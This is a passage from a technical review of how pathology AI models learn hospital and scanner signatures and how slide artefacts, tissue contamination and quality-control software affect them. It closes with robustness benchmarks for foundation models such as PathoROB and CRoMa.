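A further test checked more directly whether the model used the site. The University of Chicago was the only site where most of the breast-cancer patients had African ancestry. A model that had learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry should wrongly predict it for Chicago's patients of European ancestry. The model made this error significantly more often with ordinary folds, which mixed patients from different sites, than when each site was kept in a single fold. This is good evidence in principle, but the test included only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry. The researchers also calculated the significance from 2,206 tiles,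 and tiles from the same patient are not independent.

Preserved-site cross-validation gives a fairer estimate of accuracy but, as Dehkharghanian and colleagues point out, the model can still learn the signatures of its training sites. Couture (2022), in *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E*, nevertheless advises developers never to train and validate on patients from the same medical centre, and the results from TCGA support this advice.

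### One code, one cancer type

Keeping TCGA's sites apart is hard because each sample's source-site code identifies a combination of institution and cancer type, rather than just an institution. GDC, the US data portal that distributes TCGA, gives the example of code 02, which stands for brain tumours from the MD Anderson cancer centre. Chowdhury and Kamal checked 672 codes and found only one cancer type under each.

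A model that distinguishes cancer types across TCGA can therefore predict much of the code from the organ alone. Howard and colleagues largely avoided this by studying each cancer separately, and Dehkharghanian and colleagues did so by merging each institution's codes.

The codes can also make a test look more independent than it is. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) matched 510 codes to only 166 institution names. In one of its test sets, only one of the 92 codes also occurred in the development data, but all 54 institutions behind those codes had supplied slides for development. Researchers who combine several cancer types should therefore group patients by institution. The names also need checking, because Dehkharghanian and colleagues found some institutions listed under more than one name.

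Grouping by code may even cause a site signature to mislead the model. When Chowdhury and Kamal kept codes apart, the share of rectal cancers that their model recognised fell from 68% to 33%, mostly because it mistook them for colon cancers. The training data had lost many rectal samples, which explains part of the fall. Site signatures could also have contributed. If a hospital's colon samples were in the training data and its rectal samples were in the test data, any trace of that hospital would suggest colon cancer. Chowdhury and Kamal did not test this explanation, and they note that their method can't separate technical causes from biological ones.

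The codes also complicate comparisons within a site. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, used five foundation models to predict how many mutations a tumour has. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.88 across all cancer types, but only 0.60 to 0.69 among patients with the same code. This drop could reflect strong reliance on the site, or it could reflect cancer type, because patients with the same code also have the same type of cancer, and some types typically have far more mutations than others. A model that recognised only the organ would also do worse among patients with the same code.

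### Artefact or biology?

Howard and colleagues believe staining is the main source of the site signature. They trained a network to predict the site from clinical information alone, such as age, ancestry and tumour stage, and its average AUC was only 0.623. If differences between patients explained the signature, this network should arguably have done better.

The researchers also simulated two sites using only slides from Pittsburgh. A network had to pick out 23 target slides from 69, and the other 46 all showed tumours with oestrogen receptors. To imitate a different population, the researchers replaced some or all of the target slides with ones showing tumours that lacked these receptors. To imitate a different laboratory, they slightly altered the colours of some or all of the target slides. When every target slide had altered colours, the network reached an AUC of 1.00, and the difference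 in receptors hardly mattered. Converting the images to greyscale and evening out the contrast lowered the AUC only to 0.934.

These experiments show that a small difference in colour can outweigh a real difference between tumours, but not how much of the signature in TCGA comes from staining. Clinical records omit much of what is visible on a slide, such as how much normal tissue surrounds the tumour. The simulated laboratory also differed from the other in a single, artificial way, unlike real laboratories.

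Other misleading correlations come from biology, not the laboratory. Dawood, Branson and colleagues, in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, found that molecular features often occur together with other features of the tumour, and that models learn the combination. In breast cancer, Steiner and colleagues' five models predicted mutations in the gene *CDH1* with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.89. These mutations are common in lobular tumours, and among lobular tumours alone the AUC was only 0.49 to 0.54. The models had apparently learned to recognise lobular cancer instead of the mutation. Training and testing on different hospitals' slides would not reveal this, because lobular tumours and *CDH1* mutations occur together at every hospital.

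The cause of the signature matters most when someone tries to remove it. Suppose a number in the embedding averages 3 for advanced tumours and 1 for early ones, at every hospital. If 80% of the tumours at hospital A are advanced and 20% at hospital B, the number averages 2.6 at A and 1.4 at B. Software that corrects embeddings for batch effects might treat the difference of 1.2 as an artefact and subtract it from every patient at A. Advanced tumours would then average 1.8 at A and 3 at B, although they averaged 3 at both hospitals before the correction.

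Testing a model on slides from hospitals that weren't used in training is informative whether the model recognises a hospital by its stain or by its mix of patients, because a new hospital has neither. Such a test can still be too pessimistic. Howard and colleagues concede that it can hide a real link between tissue and outcome if the link occurs at only one site.

### Which designs can separate the two?

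To separate artefacts from biology, researchers have to change one while holding the other constant.

| Design | What stays the same | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the same slides on several scanners, as Schmitt and colleagues did | Patient, tissue, stain | Scanning |
| Send sections from the same blocks to several laboratories, as Khan and colleagues did | Patient, fixation, block | Staining |
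| Stain and scan blocks from several hospitals in one laboratory | Staining, scanning | Patients, disease, fixation |
| Scan finished slides from several hospitals on one scanner | Scanning | Patients, disease, all preparation |
| Compare the same diagnosis across hospitals | Diagnosis | Everything else |

The last design, matching slides by diagnosis, is the easiest because it works with existing images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses it to show visible differences in colour between centres. But the design only partly controls for biology, because patients with the same diagnosis can still differ in age, tumour grade or ancestry.

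Howard and colleagues suggest studying demographic features in collections stained and scanned at a single centre. If a model could still tell the hospitals apart in such a collection, the cause would have to be the patients, their disease, or how each hospital handled the tissue before staining. Differences in handling are hard to rule out because each hospital fixes its own tissue.

None of these designs shows whether a model's diagnosis depends on the signature. Researchers can test this by varying how strongly hospital and diagnosis correlate in the training data, as Carretero and colleagues did. An ideal experiment would combine the approaches by staining sections from every hospital's blocks in every laboratory and scanning each slide on every scanner. Researchers could then build training sets in which the diagnosis correlates with the laboratory but not the hospital, or with the hospital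 but not the laboratory. Rescanning TCGA's existing slides would not be enough, because each hospital's patients would still be paired with that hospital's slide preparation.

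## Which artefacts cause errors without any shortcut?

Artefacts can cause errors even when a model's predictions don't rely on which hospital a slide came from. They can hide relevant cells, make healthy cells look diseased, or add cells from another person.

### How artefacts hide or imitate disease

Blur removes fine detail first, such as the texture of nuclei, which helps to tell a tumour from healthy tissue. Dust and fibres cover cells, and a fibre can also throw the tissue around it out of focus. Air bubbles distort or blur what lies beneath them. Heavy JPEG compression smooths the texture of nuclei and can add block edges that aren't in the tissue. Stitching faults matter most to software that counts cells, because it may count a split cell twice.

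Folds are more likely to imitate disease. Light passes through several layers of tissue in a fold, so the nuclei look darker and more crowded, as they often do in tumours. *GrandQC* (Weng, Seper and colleagues, 2024) shows a fold in a bowel-cancer slide where a cell-detection model found cells that did not exist and labelled them as tumour cells. Uneven staining can imitate disease or hide it, since an overstained patch makes nuclei look abnormally dark and a pale one can make a real tumour easy to miss. The cells in stray tissue are real and may even be cancerous, but they come from another patient.

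### A stress test with synthetic artefacts

Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) measured many of these effects on one model in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*. The model detects prostate cancer by sorting tiles about 150 microns wide into tumour, benign glands and other benign tissue. Its accuracy had been above 98% on slides from outside its training data.

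The researchers used six datasets from four institutions, counting TCGA as one. The TCGA dataset came from the model's training data and served as a control. Three others were made by scanning the same 51 slides on different scanners. Each dataset had 50,000 tumour tiles, 50,000 tiles of benign glands and 20,000 of other benign tissue, all of which the model had classified correctly. They then altered every tile with one artefact at a time, mostly at several levels of severity. They pasted in dust, fibres, grease and stray cells copied from real slides, and used software to blur, compress, distort and recolour the tiles.

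| Change to the tiles | Result (F1 was 1.0 before the change) |
|---|---|
| Mirror image | Above 0.98 |
| Rotation | Above 0.976 |
| Grease from a fingerprint | Below 0.98 |
| Stretched or squeezed tissue | 0.959 to 0.980 |
| Fibre with blur around it | As low as 0.92 |
| JPEG compression | Above 0.95 down to a quality setting of 15, then a sudden fall |
| Blur | 4.95% of tumour tiles missed at the second of 16 levels, and more at each level after that |
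| Dark spots | Larger loss with more and bigger spots |
| Stray squamous cells (flat surface cells, as in skin) | Small loss from one clump, larger from two or three |
| Brightness and contrast | Some loss even from small changes |
| Staining | Substantial loss with stains that look poor |

Since the model had classified every original tile correctly, changing the tiles could only lower its F1 score. Even mirroring them, which preserves the diagnostic information, lowered the score by up to 0.02. Grease lowered it only slightly more, so much of its effect may come from tiles that were already borderline. Fibres did clearly more harm. The model would have an F1 of 0.92, for example, if it missed 8% of the tumour tiles and raised false alarms on 8% of the benign glands.

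Blur is a particular concern because people may not notice it. Pathologists still found the second level of blur tolerable, but the model missed 2,476 of 50,000 tumour tiles at that level. Judging brightness by eye may also be risky. The model did unusually badly on one dataset when the researchers raised brightness or contrast, and the operator had set up that dataset's scanner according to personal taste.

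Overall, missed cancers slightly outnumbered false alarms. Blur mainly caused missed cancers, while compression and grease caused both errors about equally. Distorted tissue produced the most false alarms of any artefact, and for staining, the more common error depended on the stain. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues consider missed cancers the more dangerous error, because a pathologist will normally check a region the model highlights but may not check one it doesn't.

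Nearly all the false alarms came from benign glands rather than fat, muscle or other tissue. In the three scans of the same slides, several artefacts caused up to four times as many false alarms as in the two other hospital datasets. The benign tiles in these scans came from right beside tumours and often contained precancerous changes, so the model gave them a higher probability of cancer even without artefacts. Similarly, the tumours that the model missed under blur mostly resembled healthy tissue or filled very little of the tile, so losing a little evidence was enough for the model to miss them.

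The test has several limits. It altered every tile, so it shows the loss per affected tile rather than per slide. On a real slide, a fibre might cover only a few tiles. The test also used one model, one kind of cancer, and a handful of templates for each pasted artefact. Real artefacts can also occur together.

The researchers left out pen marks, which they consider avoidable, and folds, which are hard to simulate. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues, 2023) cites a separate stress test by Wang and colleagues that did include digital folds. Misclassification in that test increased with severity, but digital folds may not closely resemble real ones.

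### Blur can be unfamiliar as well as destructive

A model may fail on a blurred tile because the blur has removed the information it needs, or because it never learned to use what is left. Xiang, Liu and Rantalainen (2025) provide evidence for the second explanation in *A mixture of experts (MoE) model to improve AI-based computational pathology prediction*. They used slides from 916 patients to separate grade 1 from grade 3 breast cancers, with embeddings from the foundation model UNI and a downstream model trained on sharp tiles. The model's AUC was 0.928 under moderate blur, but fell to 0.577, little better than chance, when they blurred all the tiles so heavily that most cell structures disappeared.

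They then trained downstream models, each on tiles with a different level of blur. Software measured each tile's sharpness and chose the matching model. This raised the AUC under heavy blur from 0.577 to 0.879, so the embeddings still contained much of the information about grade. But the blur was artificial, and real focusing errors may destroy more information. On the 100 blurriest real slides for each task, the method improved predictions of grade, PR and HER2 but made predictions of ER slightly worse.

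A few sharp tiles also helped a lot. The original model still reached 0.861 when 80% of the tiles were heavily blurred, 10% moderately and 10% slightly or not at all. This suggests that a blurred patch does limited harm if the evidence also appears elsewhere on the slide.

Experiments disagree about which artefact is worst. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve foundation models and found that noise, brightness changes and JPEG compression did the most damage, while the models tolerated blur well. But they searched for the most harmful version of each change within a chosen range, and a wider range for blur could have reversed the order. The task matters too. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026), which deals with very small images of cells, reports large losses in performance under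 strong blur for every model, with foundation models no more resistant than small ones.

### Tissue from another patient

Tissue can reach the wrong slide through a dirty instrument, shared processing fluid, or the warm water on which technicians float the sections. Surveys cited by Irmakci and colleagues found such contaminants on up to 3% of slides, with an average size of about 1 mm². About 13% of the contaminants looked like tumours, but only 0.4% carried a high risk of misdiagnosis. Pathologists learn early in training to recognise and disregard foreign tissue.

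To test how models respond to foreign tissue on a slide, the researchers trained four slide-level models, three for placentas and one for prostate biopsies. They scanned one slide each of several other tissues, randomly selected tiles from them, and added their embeddings to those of a patient's slide. The patient's own tiles stayed the same, so any new error came from the added tissue. In the table, 10% means ten foreign tiles for every hundred of the patient's.

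| Task | Added tissue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect damaged arteries in the placenta | Prostate, 1% | Balanced accuracy 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Estimate the length of pregnancy | Bladder, 30% | Average error 1.66 weeks | 6.87 weeks |
| Classify placental lesions | Blood, 20% | 4 slides wrongly classified as clots | 26.5 on average |
| Detect prostate cancer | Bladder, 10% | 20 false alarms in 314 benign samples | 51 on average |
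| Detect prostate cancer | Ten selected bladder tiles | 20 false alarms in 314 benign samples | 306 in 316 |

Different tissues caused different errors. Bladder and small bowel caused false alarms for damaged arteries, while blood and prostate caused missed cases. In the pregnancy task, bladder lowered nearly all the estimates by a similar amount. R², a measure of fit that here depended mainly on the order of the estimates, therefore fell only from 0.75 to 0.72, even though the estimates were almost seven weeks off. A change of scanner can likewise cause errors that barely affect the AUC.

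The 97% false-alarm rate in the last row is close to a worst case, because the researchers picked the ten bladder tiles that had received the most attention. The bladder slide also showed a low-grade tumour, so the model was reacting to real tumour tissue from the wrong organ. But the tissue covered only 0.033 mm² according to the paper, or 0.14 mm² based on the stated tile size and magnification, and both areas are far smaller than the average contaminant.

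The study used one slide per tissue, so its results are weak evidence of how harmful bladder or prostate contamination is in general. The encoders had also learned from everyday photographs, so a pathology foundation model might respond differently. Northwestern University's *When lab trained AI meets the real world mistakes can happen* (2024) describes the work as the first study of how tissue contamination affects machine-learning models, so there is little evidence for the exact error rates.

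Some foreign tissue is to be expected. Blood can make up a third of the tissue on a placenta slide, and a biopsy needle that passes through the rectum can bring bowel tissue with it. A hospital that changes its biopsy method may therefore change the input to its models on many slides at once.

### Why a few foreign tiles can decide the result

Attention pooling, which lets a small tumour stand out on a large slide, can do the same for a small contaminant. The network gives each tile a raw score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights with

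aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all tiles on the slide. The exponential greatly magnifies differences between scores. Suppose a benign slide has 1,000 tiles with a score of 0, and ten foreign tiles have a score of 5. Since exp(5) is about 148, the foreign tiles get 1,484 / (1,000 + 1,484), or 60% of the weight, although they make up only 1% of the tiles.

If a linear classifier gives the patient's tiles a log-odds of −3 for cancer and the foreign tiles +3, the slide's weighted log-odds are 0.40 × (−3) + 0.60 × 3 = 0.6, which is a cancer probability of about 0.65. A plain average would have given a probability of 0.05.

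Training does little to keep a model from giving attention to contaminating tissue. A model trained only on prostate biopsies has not learned to give bladder tissue a low attention score, so the score depends on which features bladder shares with prostate. In one biopsy with 10% added bladder tissue, three of the four tiles with the most attention were bladder.

High attention does not always lead to an error. The pregnancy model gave a lot of weight to umbilical cord, but its estimates hardly changed. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), a study of brain and spinal cord tissue, examined the five highest-attention tiles on each slide. The share containing blood from the sampling procedure ranged from 4% with the foundation model UNI2-h to 27% with Virchow2. This share was no higher on slides the model got wrong than on those it got right. Blood may have carried little evidence for any diagnosis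 in that task.

### Software that looks for artefacts

Quality-control software checks a slide for artefacts before a diagnostic model processes it. GrandQC is a free program from Weng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the stress test. One of its two networks separates tissue from background, and the other marks blur, folds, pen marks, dark spots, foreign objects, air bubbles and the edges of the cover glass. GrandQC does not assess differences in staining, and its developers trained it only on H&E slides.

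The tissue network reached a Dice score of 0.957 on 100 slides. To test the artefact network, a technician deliberately produced artefacts on 318 slides, and analysts outlined the artefacts by hand. The network's Dice score for artefact-free tissue was 0.919 to 0.938, depending on the magnification. Scores for individual artefacts were lower, largely because the network mislabelled one kind as another, which hardly matters if the aim is to exclude them all. It also sometimes labelled the dark pigment in melanomas as air bubbles, which is more serious because excluding those areas would remove part of the tumour.

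GrandQC did better on this test set than three other free programs, including the Oxford group's. Other detectors also flag a lot of clean tissue. Kanwal, Khoraminia and colleagues (2024), in *Equipping Computational Pathology Systems with Artifact Processing Pipelines*, report a sensitivity of 97.9% and an F1 of 86.2%. If both figures refer to the same tiles and class, about 23% of the tiles flagged as artefacts were clean. The detector in *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) flagged 23% of the tissue in clean images, and 59% in the seven from the prostate. A version trained on more carefully selected images lowered these figures to 18% and 28%, but its sensitivity for folds was still only 55%.

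Borrecho and colleagues (2026) ran GrandQC on all 544 biopsy slides that a Portuguese laboratory had scanned on one day (*GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*). They added a script that calculates how much of the tissue each artefact covers. Processing took a median of 24 seconds per slide, fast enough for an overnight run. GrandQC marked a median of 1.46% of the tissue per slide as affected, mostly by dark spots and blur. On 67 slides, it marked more than 10%.

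The researchers did not check most of these detections, so the figures count what the software marked, not actual artefacts. They could be certain about pen marks, because the laboratory scans its slides before pathologists write on them. None of the 544 slides had pen marks, but GrandQC detected them on 454. Most of these false detections were tiny, but on 58 slides they covered at least 1% of the tissue. Some were burnt tissue edges or the ink that marks surgical margins. A laboratory that automatically removed every "pen mark" would lose real tissue, possibly at the margin the surgeon is asking about.

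### Removing damaged regions or learning from them

Masking artefacts prevents some errors. Weng and colleagues ran two cancer models on benign regions, and artefacts caused false tumour detections in 7 of 33 bowel regions and 18 of 105 lung regions. There were none after GrandQC masked the artefacts. But because these regions contained no cancer, the test could not show whether masking also causes models to miss tumours. The researchers acknowledge that masking does not recover the tissue an artefact obscures, and suggest alerting a pathologist when the masked area is large.

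The alert matters most for biopsies, which are small and often impossible to repeat. If the software removes a fold that contains the only tumour gland, the model will analyse nothing but healthy tissue and may report a benign result with high confidence.

A model's grade can change depending on which tissue reaches it. *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms* (Boman, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of separating tissue from background, using the same prostate-grading model with both. A brightness-based method found no tissue in 116 samples, and a neural network found none in 22. Where both found tissue, overall agreement with pathologists was about the same, but the model's grade differed between the two methods on 120 of 3,459 cancer slides (3.5%). The overall agreement figures do not show these differences, and they exclude the samples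 in which a method found no tissue.

A laboratory can limit the risk by recording how much tissue the software removed and not accepting a benign result when the loss is large. It can then rescan the slide or cut another section. This is usually easy when the problem is a fibre or a blurred patch, but if no tissue is left in the block, a pathologist has to judge the damaged tissue directly.

The alternative is to train models on imperfect slides. Irmakci and colleagues cite work by Wright and colleagues in which adding tiles with artefacts to the training data made a model more robust without reducing its performance on clean images. In the blur study by Xiang and colleagues, however, a simpler network trained only on moderately blurred tiles had an AUC of 0.750 on sharp tiles, compared with 0.887 for a network trained on sharp tiles. They did not test a network trained on both sharp and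 blurred tiles.

Ianni, Soans and colleagues (2020), in *Tailored for Real-World*, used uncurated slides mainly for testing. They trained a system on 5,070 skin slides from one laboratory to sort specimens into four broad groups. They then adjusted it with about 520 slides from each of three other laboratories and tested it on 13,537 further slides from those laboratories, excluding none. Some of the test slides had folds, bubbles, blur or pen marks, and some had no tissue.

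The system was right for 78% of specimens. It could withhold an answer when its confidence was low. At the strictest setting, it answered for only 20% of specimens and was 98% accurate on those. At a more lenient setting, it answered for 46% and was 94% accurate. The study gives a realistic estimate of performance, but it does not show how many of the errors came from artefacts and how many from difficult diagnoses.

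Ianni and colleagues do not think uncurated data is enough by itself. They recommend making sure it covers the full range of diseases, laboratories and artefacts that a system will be used on. They also warn that a model trained on such data can learn to use pen ink as a shortcut.

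## Do foundation models remove the problem?

Developers pretrain foundation models on slides from many laboratories and scanners, which may make the models less sensitive to site signatures. *What are foundation models doing for pathology*, a 2026 article in The Pathologist magazine, argues that such varied data makes a model more likely to learn robust features, so that downstream models can rely on biology. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* also predicts that foundation models will handle new stains and scanners better than networks trained on everyday photographs, but it cites a benchmark in which their performance still varied between sites.

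In experiments, foundation models tolerate many changes to an image better than older networks do. But every one that researchers have tested still encodes which hospital a slide came from, and in some, the hospital affects the embeddings more than the diagnosis does.

### Why pretraining can preserve a scanner's trace

Many pathology foundation models learn by variants of a method called DINO, according to *Nanopath* (2026), which describes a framework for training small ones. Software cuts several crops from one tile and usually varies their colours a little. A student network then learns to give each crop the same output that a teacher network gives to other crops of that tile. The teacher is a slowly updated average of the student. Training must also stop the network from giving every tile the same output, so it favours features that differ between tiles.

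A feature that represents the scanner's sharpness meets both requirements. It helps the student match the teacher because all the crops of a tile went through the same stain bath and scanner. It also helps keep outputs apart because it differs between tiles from different scanners.

Random colour changes counter this only for the traces they imitate. If the software shifts the hue of each crop separately, hue becomes less useful for matching crops. Sharpness, compression and fine texture remain useful unless the software varies them too.

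Adding slides from more laboratories doesn't directly train the network to discard traces of slide preparation and scanning. It can help indirectly, because examples of the same kind of tissue from many sources give the network more opportunity to learn their common features. But the network can learn those features and still keep the traces.

### How the robustness index works

The robustness index measures whether biology or the medical centre has more influence on which embeddings lie close together. For each tile, software finds the k nearest embeddings from other slides and counts two kinds of neighbours:

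- SO neighbours have the same biological class but come from another centre.
- OS neighbours have another class but come from the same centre.

The index adds up these counts over all tiles and calculates

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

If there are 30 SO neighbours and 20 OS neighbours, the index is 30/50 = 0.6. A value of 1 means that all the counted neighbours share the biological class but not the centre, 0 means that they all share the centre but not the class, and 0.5 means that the two groups are equal in number. The index excludes neighbours that share neither class nor centre. It also excludes those that share both, since either could be the reason they are close.

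An earlier version, published in January 2025 by de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, divided the number of neighbours with the same class by the number from the same centre. If 45 more neighbours in the example share both class and centre, the old ratio is (45 + 30)/(45 + 20) = 1.15. It exceeds 1 whenever SO is larger than OS, so 1 on the old scale corresponds to 0.5 on the new one. The 45 neighbours are counted in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1 and makes differences between models look smaller.

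De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on TCGA tiles covering five cancer types and five centres. They gave each model a robustness score, which is above 1 when a tile's 50 nearest neighbours in the model's embeddings share its cancer type more often than its centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h both scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A linear classifier identified the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy.

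They also examined the errors of a simple classifier that gives each tile the most common label among its neighbours. For breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for an error would come from the tile's own centre by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from that centre. This is stronger evidence than the 99.3% because it connects the centre to errors.

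### What PathoROB found

PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, introduced the SO/(SO + OS) version of the index. It tests 20 foundation models on about 100,000 tiles from four datasets, which cover 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. None was fully robust. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, reports that the medical centre could be identified from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy.

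The 2025 preprint had the same number of models, classes and centres as the published version. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* quotes the preprint's robustness scores as ranging from 0.463 to 0.877. The published version adds tests of slide-level predictions and of searches for similar cases. Kömen and colleagues dropped "clinical blunders" from the abstract but kept the warning about major diagnostic errors.

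An average score can hide large differences between datasets. Filiot and colleagues tested ten models on three of PathoROB's datasets before trying to make the models more robust. The table shows the robustness index for six of these models.

| Foundation model | Cancer types (TCGA) | Lymph nodes (Camelyon) | Oesophagus (Tolkach ESCA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
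| Virchow2 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.918 | 0.811 |
| UNI2-h | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.737 | 0.382 | 0.746 | 0.622 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

Phikon-v2 scored 0.019 on Camelyon, which means that 98% of the neighbours counted by the index came from the same centre as the tile but belonged to the wrong class. A nearest-neighbour classifier using its embeddings can still tell tumour from normal tissue with about 95% accuracy on this dataset, because most of a tile's closest neighbours share both its class and its centre, and the index ignores those. Tumour and normal tiles are well separated within each centre, but a tumour tile usually lies closer to normal tiles from its own centre than to tumour tiles from the other one.

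The scanner seems to account for a large part of the signature in Camelyon. Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2's embeddings of images from five Dutch centres. The three centres that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster, while the other two, which each used a different scanner, each formed their own. The centres may also prepare slides differently, but any such differences did not separate the first three.

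### What happens when hospital and diagnosis go together

A low index matters most when the training data link the hospital to the diagnosis. PathoROB tests this in much the same way as Carretero and colleagues did, by training linear probes on sets of tiles in which the link gets stronger step by step. Cramér's V measures the strength of the link, from 0 when hospital and class are unrelated to 1 when each fully determines the other.

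For example, a training set might contain 200 tumour tiles and 200 normal tiles, with half of the 400 coming from each of two hospitals. Hospital A supplies 100 of the tumour tiles at V = 0, 150 at V = 0.5, and all 200 at V = 1, when every normal tile comes from hospital B. In the test tiles, hospital and tissue type are not linked, so a probe that relies on the hospital will make more mistakes as V rises.

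In one error BIFOLD describes, a model confidently classified a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. Kömen and colleagues found that using a more robust foundation model and correcting the embeddings afterwards each reduced the risk of such errors, but neither removed it.

PathoROB summarises each model's loss as a percentage of its initial accuracy, which can understate the loss in weak models. With two classes, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.79 are both losses of about 17%. But the first model has fallen to chance, while the second has lost only about 35% of its margin above chance.

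### Why foundation models can still beat older networks

Yajnik and colleagues, whose tests of altered images are described earlier, reached a more favourable conclusion in July 2026. They used REET, their toolbox for testing robustness, to compare the twelve foundation models with two ResNets, the kind of convolutional network that earlier pathology models used. For each encoder, they trained a linear classifier on tiles from four datasets and averaged its AUC over increasingly strong changes to the test tiles. The foundation models consistently did better than the ResNets.

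In a second test, the researchers grouped tiles with similar embeddings and put each group entirely into one fold, so that the test tiles were unlike the training tiles. Average AUC fell by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on another. The large and medium-sized foundation models lost about 0.07 on average, while ResNets and early foundation models lost up to 0.36. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, the soft-tissue tumour study mentioned earlier, reports similar results.

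These results are consistent with PathoROB. REET shows that foundation models are more robust than ResNets, but it does not show that they are unaffected by which hospital a slide came from. It also did not train any classifier on data in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis, so training did not particularly reward using the site signature. The two tests differ most clearly on Phikon-v2, which was among the most robust models under REET's image changes but had the lowest average index of the ten that Filiot and colleagues tested.

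An example with invented distances shows how a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose an older network places tumour and normal tiles 1 unit apart, and tiles from two hospitals 0.5 units apart. A foundation model places tumour and normal tiles 4 units apart, and the hospitals 6 units apart. If tiles scatter by about 1 unit in both models, the foundation model separates tumour from normal tissue much better at either hospital, because noise has to move a tile much further to cause an error. But its tumour tiles from hospital A are closer to normal tiles from A (4 units) than to tumour tiles from hospital B (6 units). If a classifier is trained on data that link hospital and diagnosis, the hospital will be the easier signal for it to use.

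### CRoMa measures distances instead of counting neighbours

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, by Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (July 2026), proposes CRoMa as an alternative to the robustness index. The paper criticises the index for ignoring how far away the neighbours are and for leaving out every tile that has no SO or OS neighbour among its k nearest.

On Camelyon, this excludes most of the data. PathoROB sets k so that neighbours predict the biological class well, which gave k = 11, but the first SO or OS neighbour typically appeared at about rank 149. Depending on the model, 10% to 46% of the tiles contributed to the index, and different models were scored on different tiles. Phikon-v2's very low score on this dataset is based on about 17% of the tiles. The problem is much smaller on the other two datasets, where at least 67% of the tiles contributed.

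CRoMa searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest SO and the five nearest OS neighbours of each tile. It then compares their average distances, d(SO) and d(OS):

CRoMa = (d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO))

If the SO neighbours are 0.20 away on average and the OS neighbours 0.30, CRoMa is (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.2. CRoMa is positive when biology dominates around that tile and negative when the centre does. Doubling every distance wouldn't change the result, so a model can't score well just by placing all its embeddings close together.

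Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology models, plus DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday photographs. The table shows some of their results on Camelyon. The two accuracies come from nearest-neighbour classifiers, and the last column gives the share of tiles with a CRoMa of 0 or less.

| Model | Tumour accuracy | Centre accuracy | Robustness index | Median CRoMa | Tiles at 0 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
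| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Even the best models had thousands of tiles for which the centre dominated. DINOv2-B had a higher median score than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although all 20 were better at recognising tumours. Pretraining on slides evidently made many of them better at recognising tumours, but improved their ability to identify the centre even more.

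CRoMa predicts shortcut learning about as well as the robustness index. The researchers repeated PathoROB's experiment, in which hospital and class are increasingly linked, and corrected for how much accuracy each model could lose. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between median CRoMa and resistance to the shortcut was 0.88 to 0.93, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 for the index. On tiles from new centres, CRoMa's correlation was lower, at 0.64 to 0.85, presumably because models can fail there for other reasons too.

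A much simpler measure, how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier recognises the centre, ranks the models in nearly the same order. On Camelyon, this accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.94 with median CRoMa and −0.95 with the index. CRoMa therefore adds little for comparing models. Its advantage is that it gives every tile a score, which could help developers find the tissue types or hospitals where a model is most vulnerable, though Grisi and colleagues have not yet demonstrated this use. *Nanopath* switched from the index to CRoMa in September 2026 because CRoMa scores every model on the same tiles and takes distance into account.

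### Does a bigger model help?

The evidence on whether bigger models are more robust is mixed, partly because "bigger" can refer to the network or to its training data. Yajnik and colleagues found little improvement in robustness beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best on PathoROB, along with models that also learned from text. In the preprint, the correlation between the amount of training data and robustness was 0.692.

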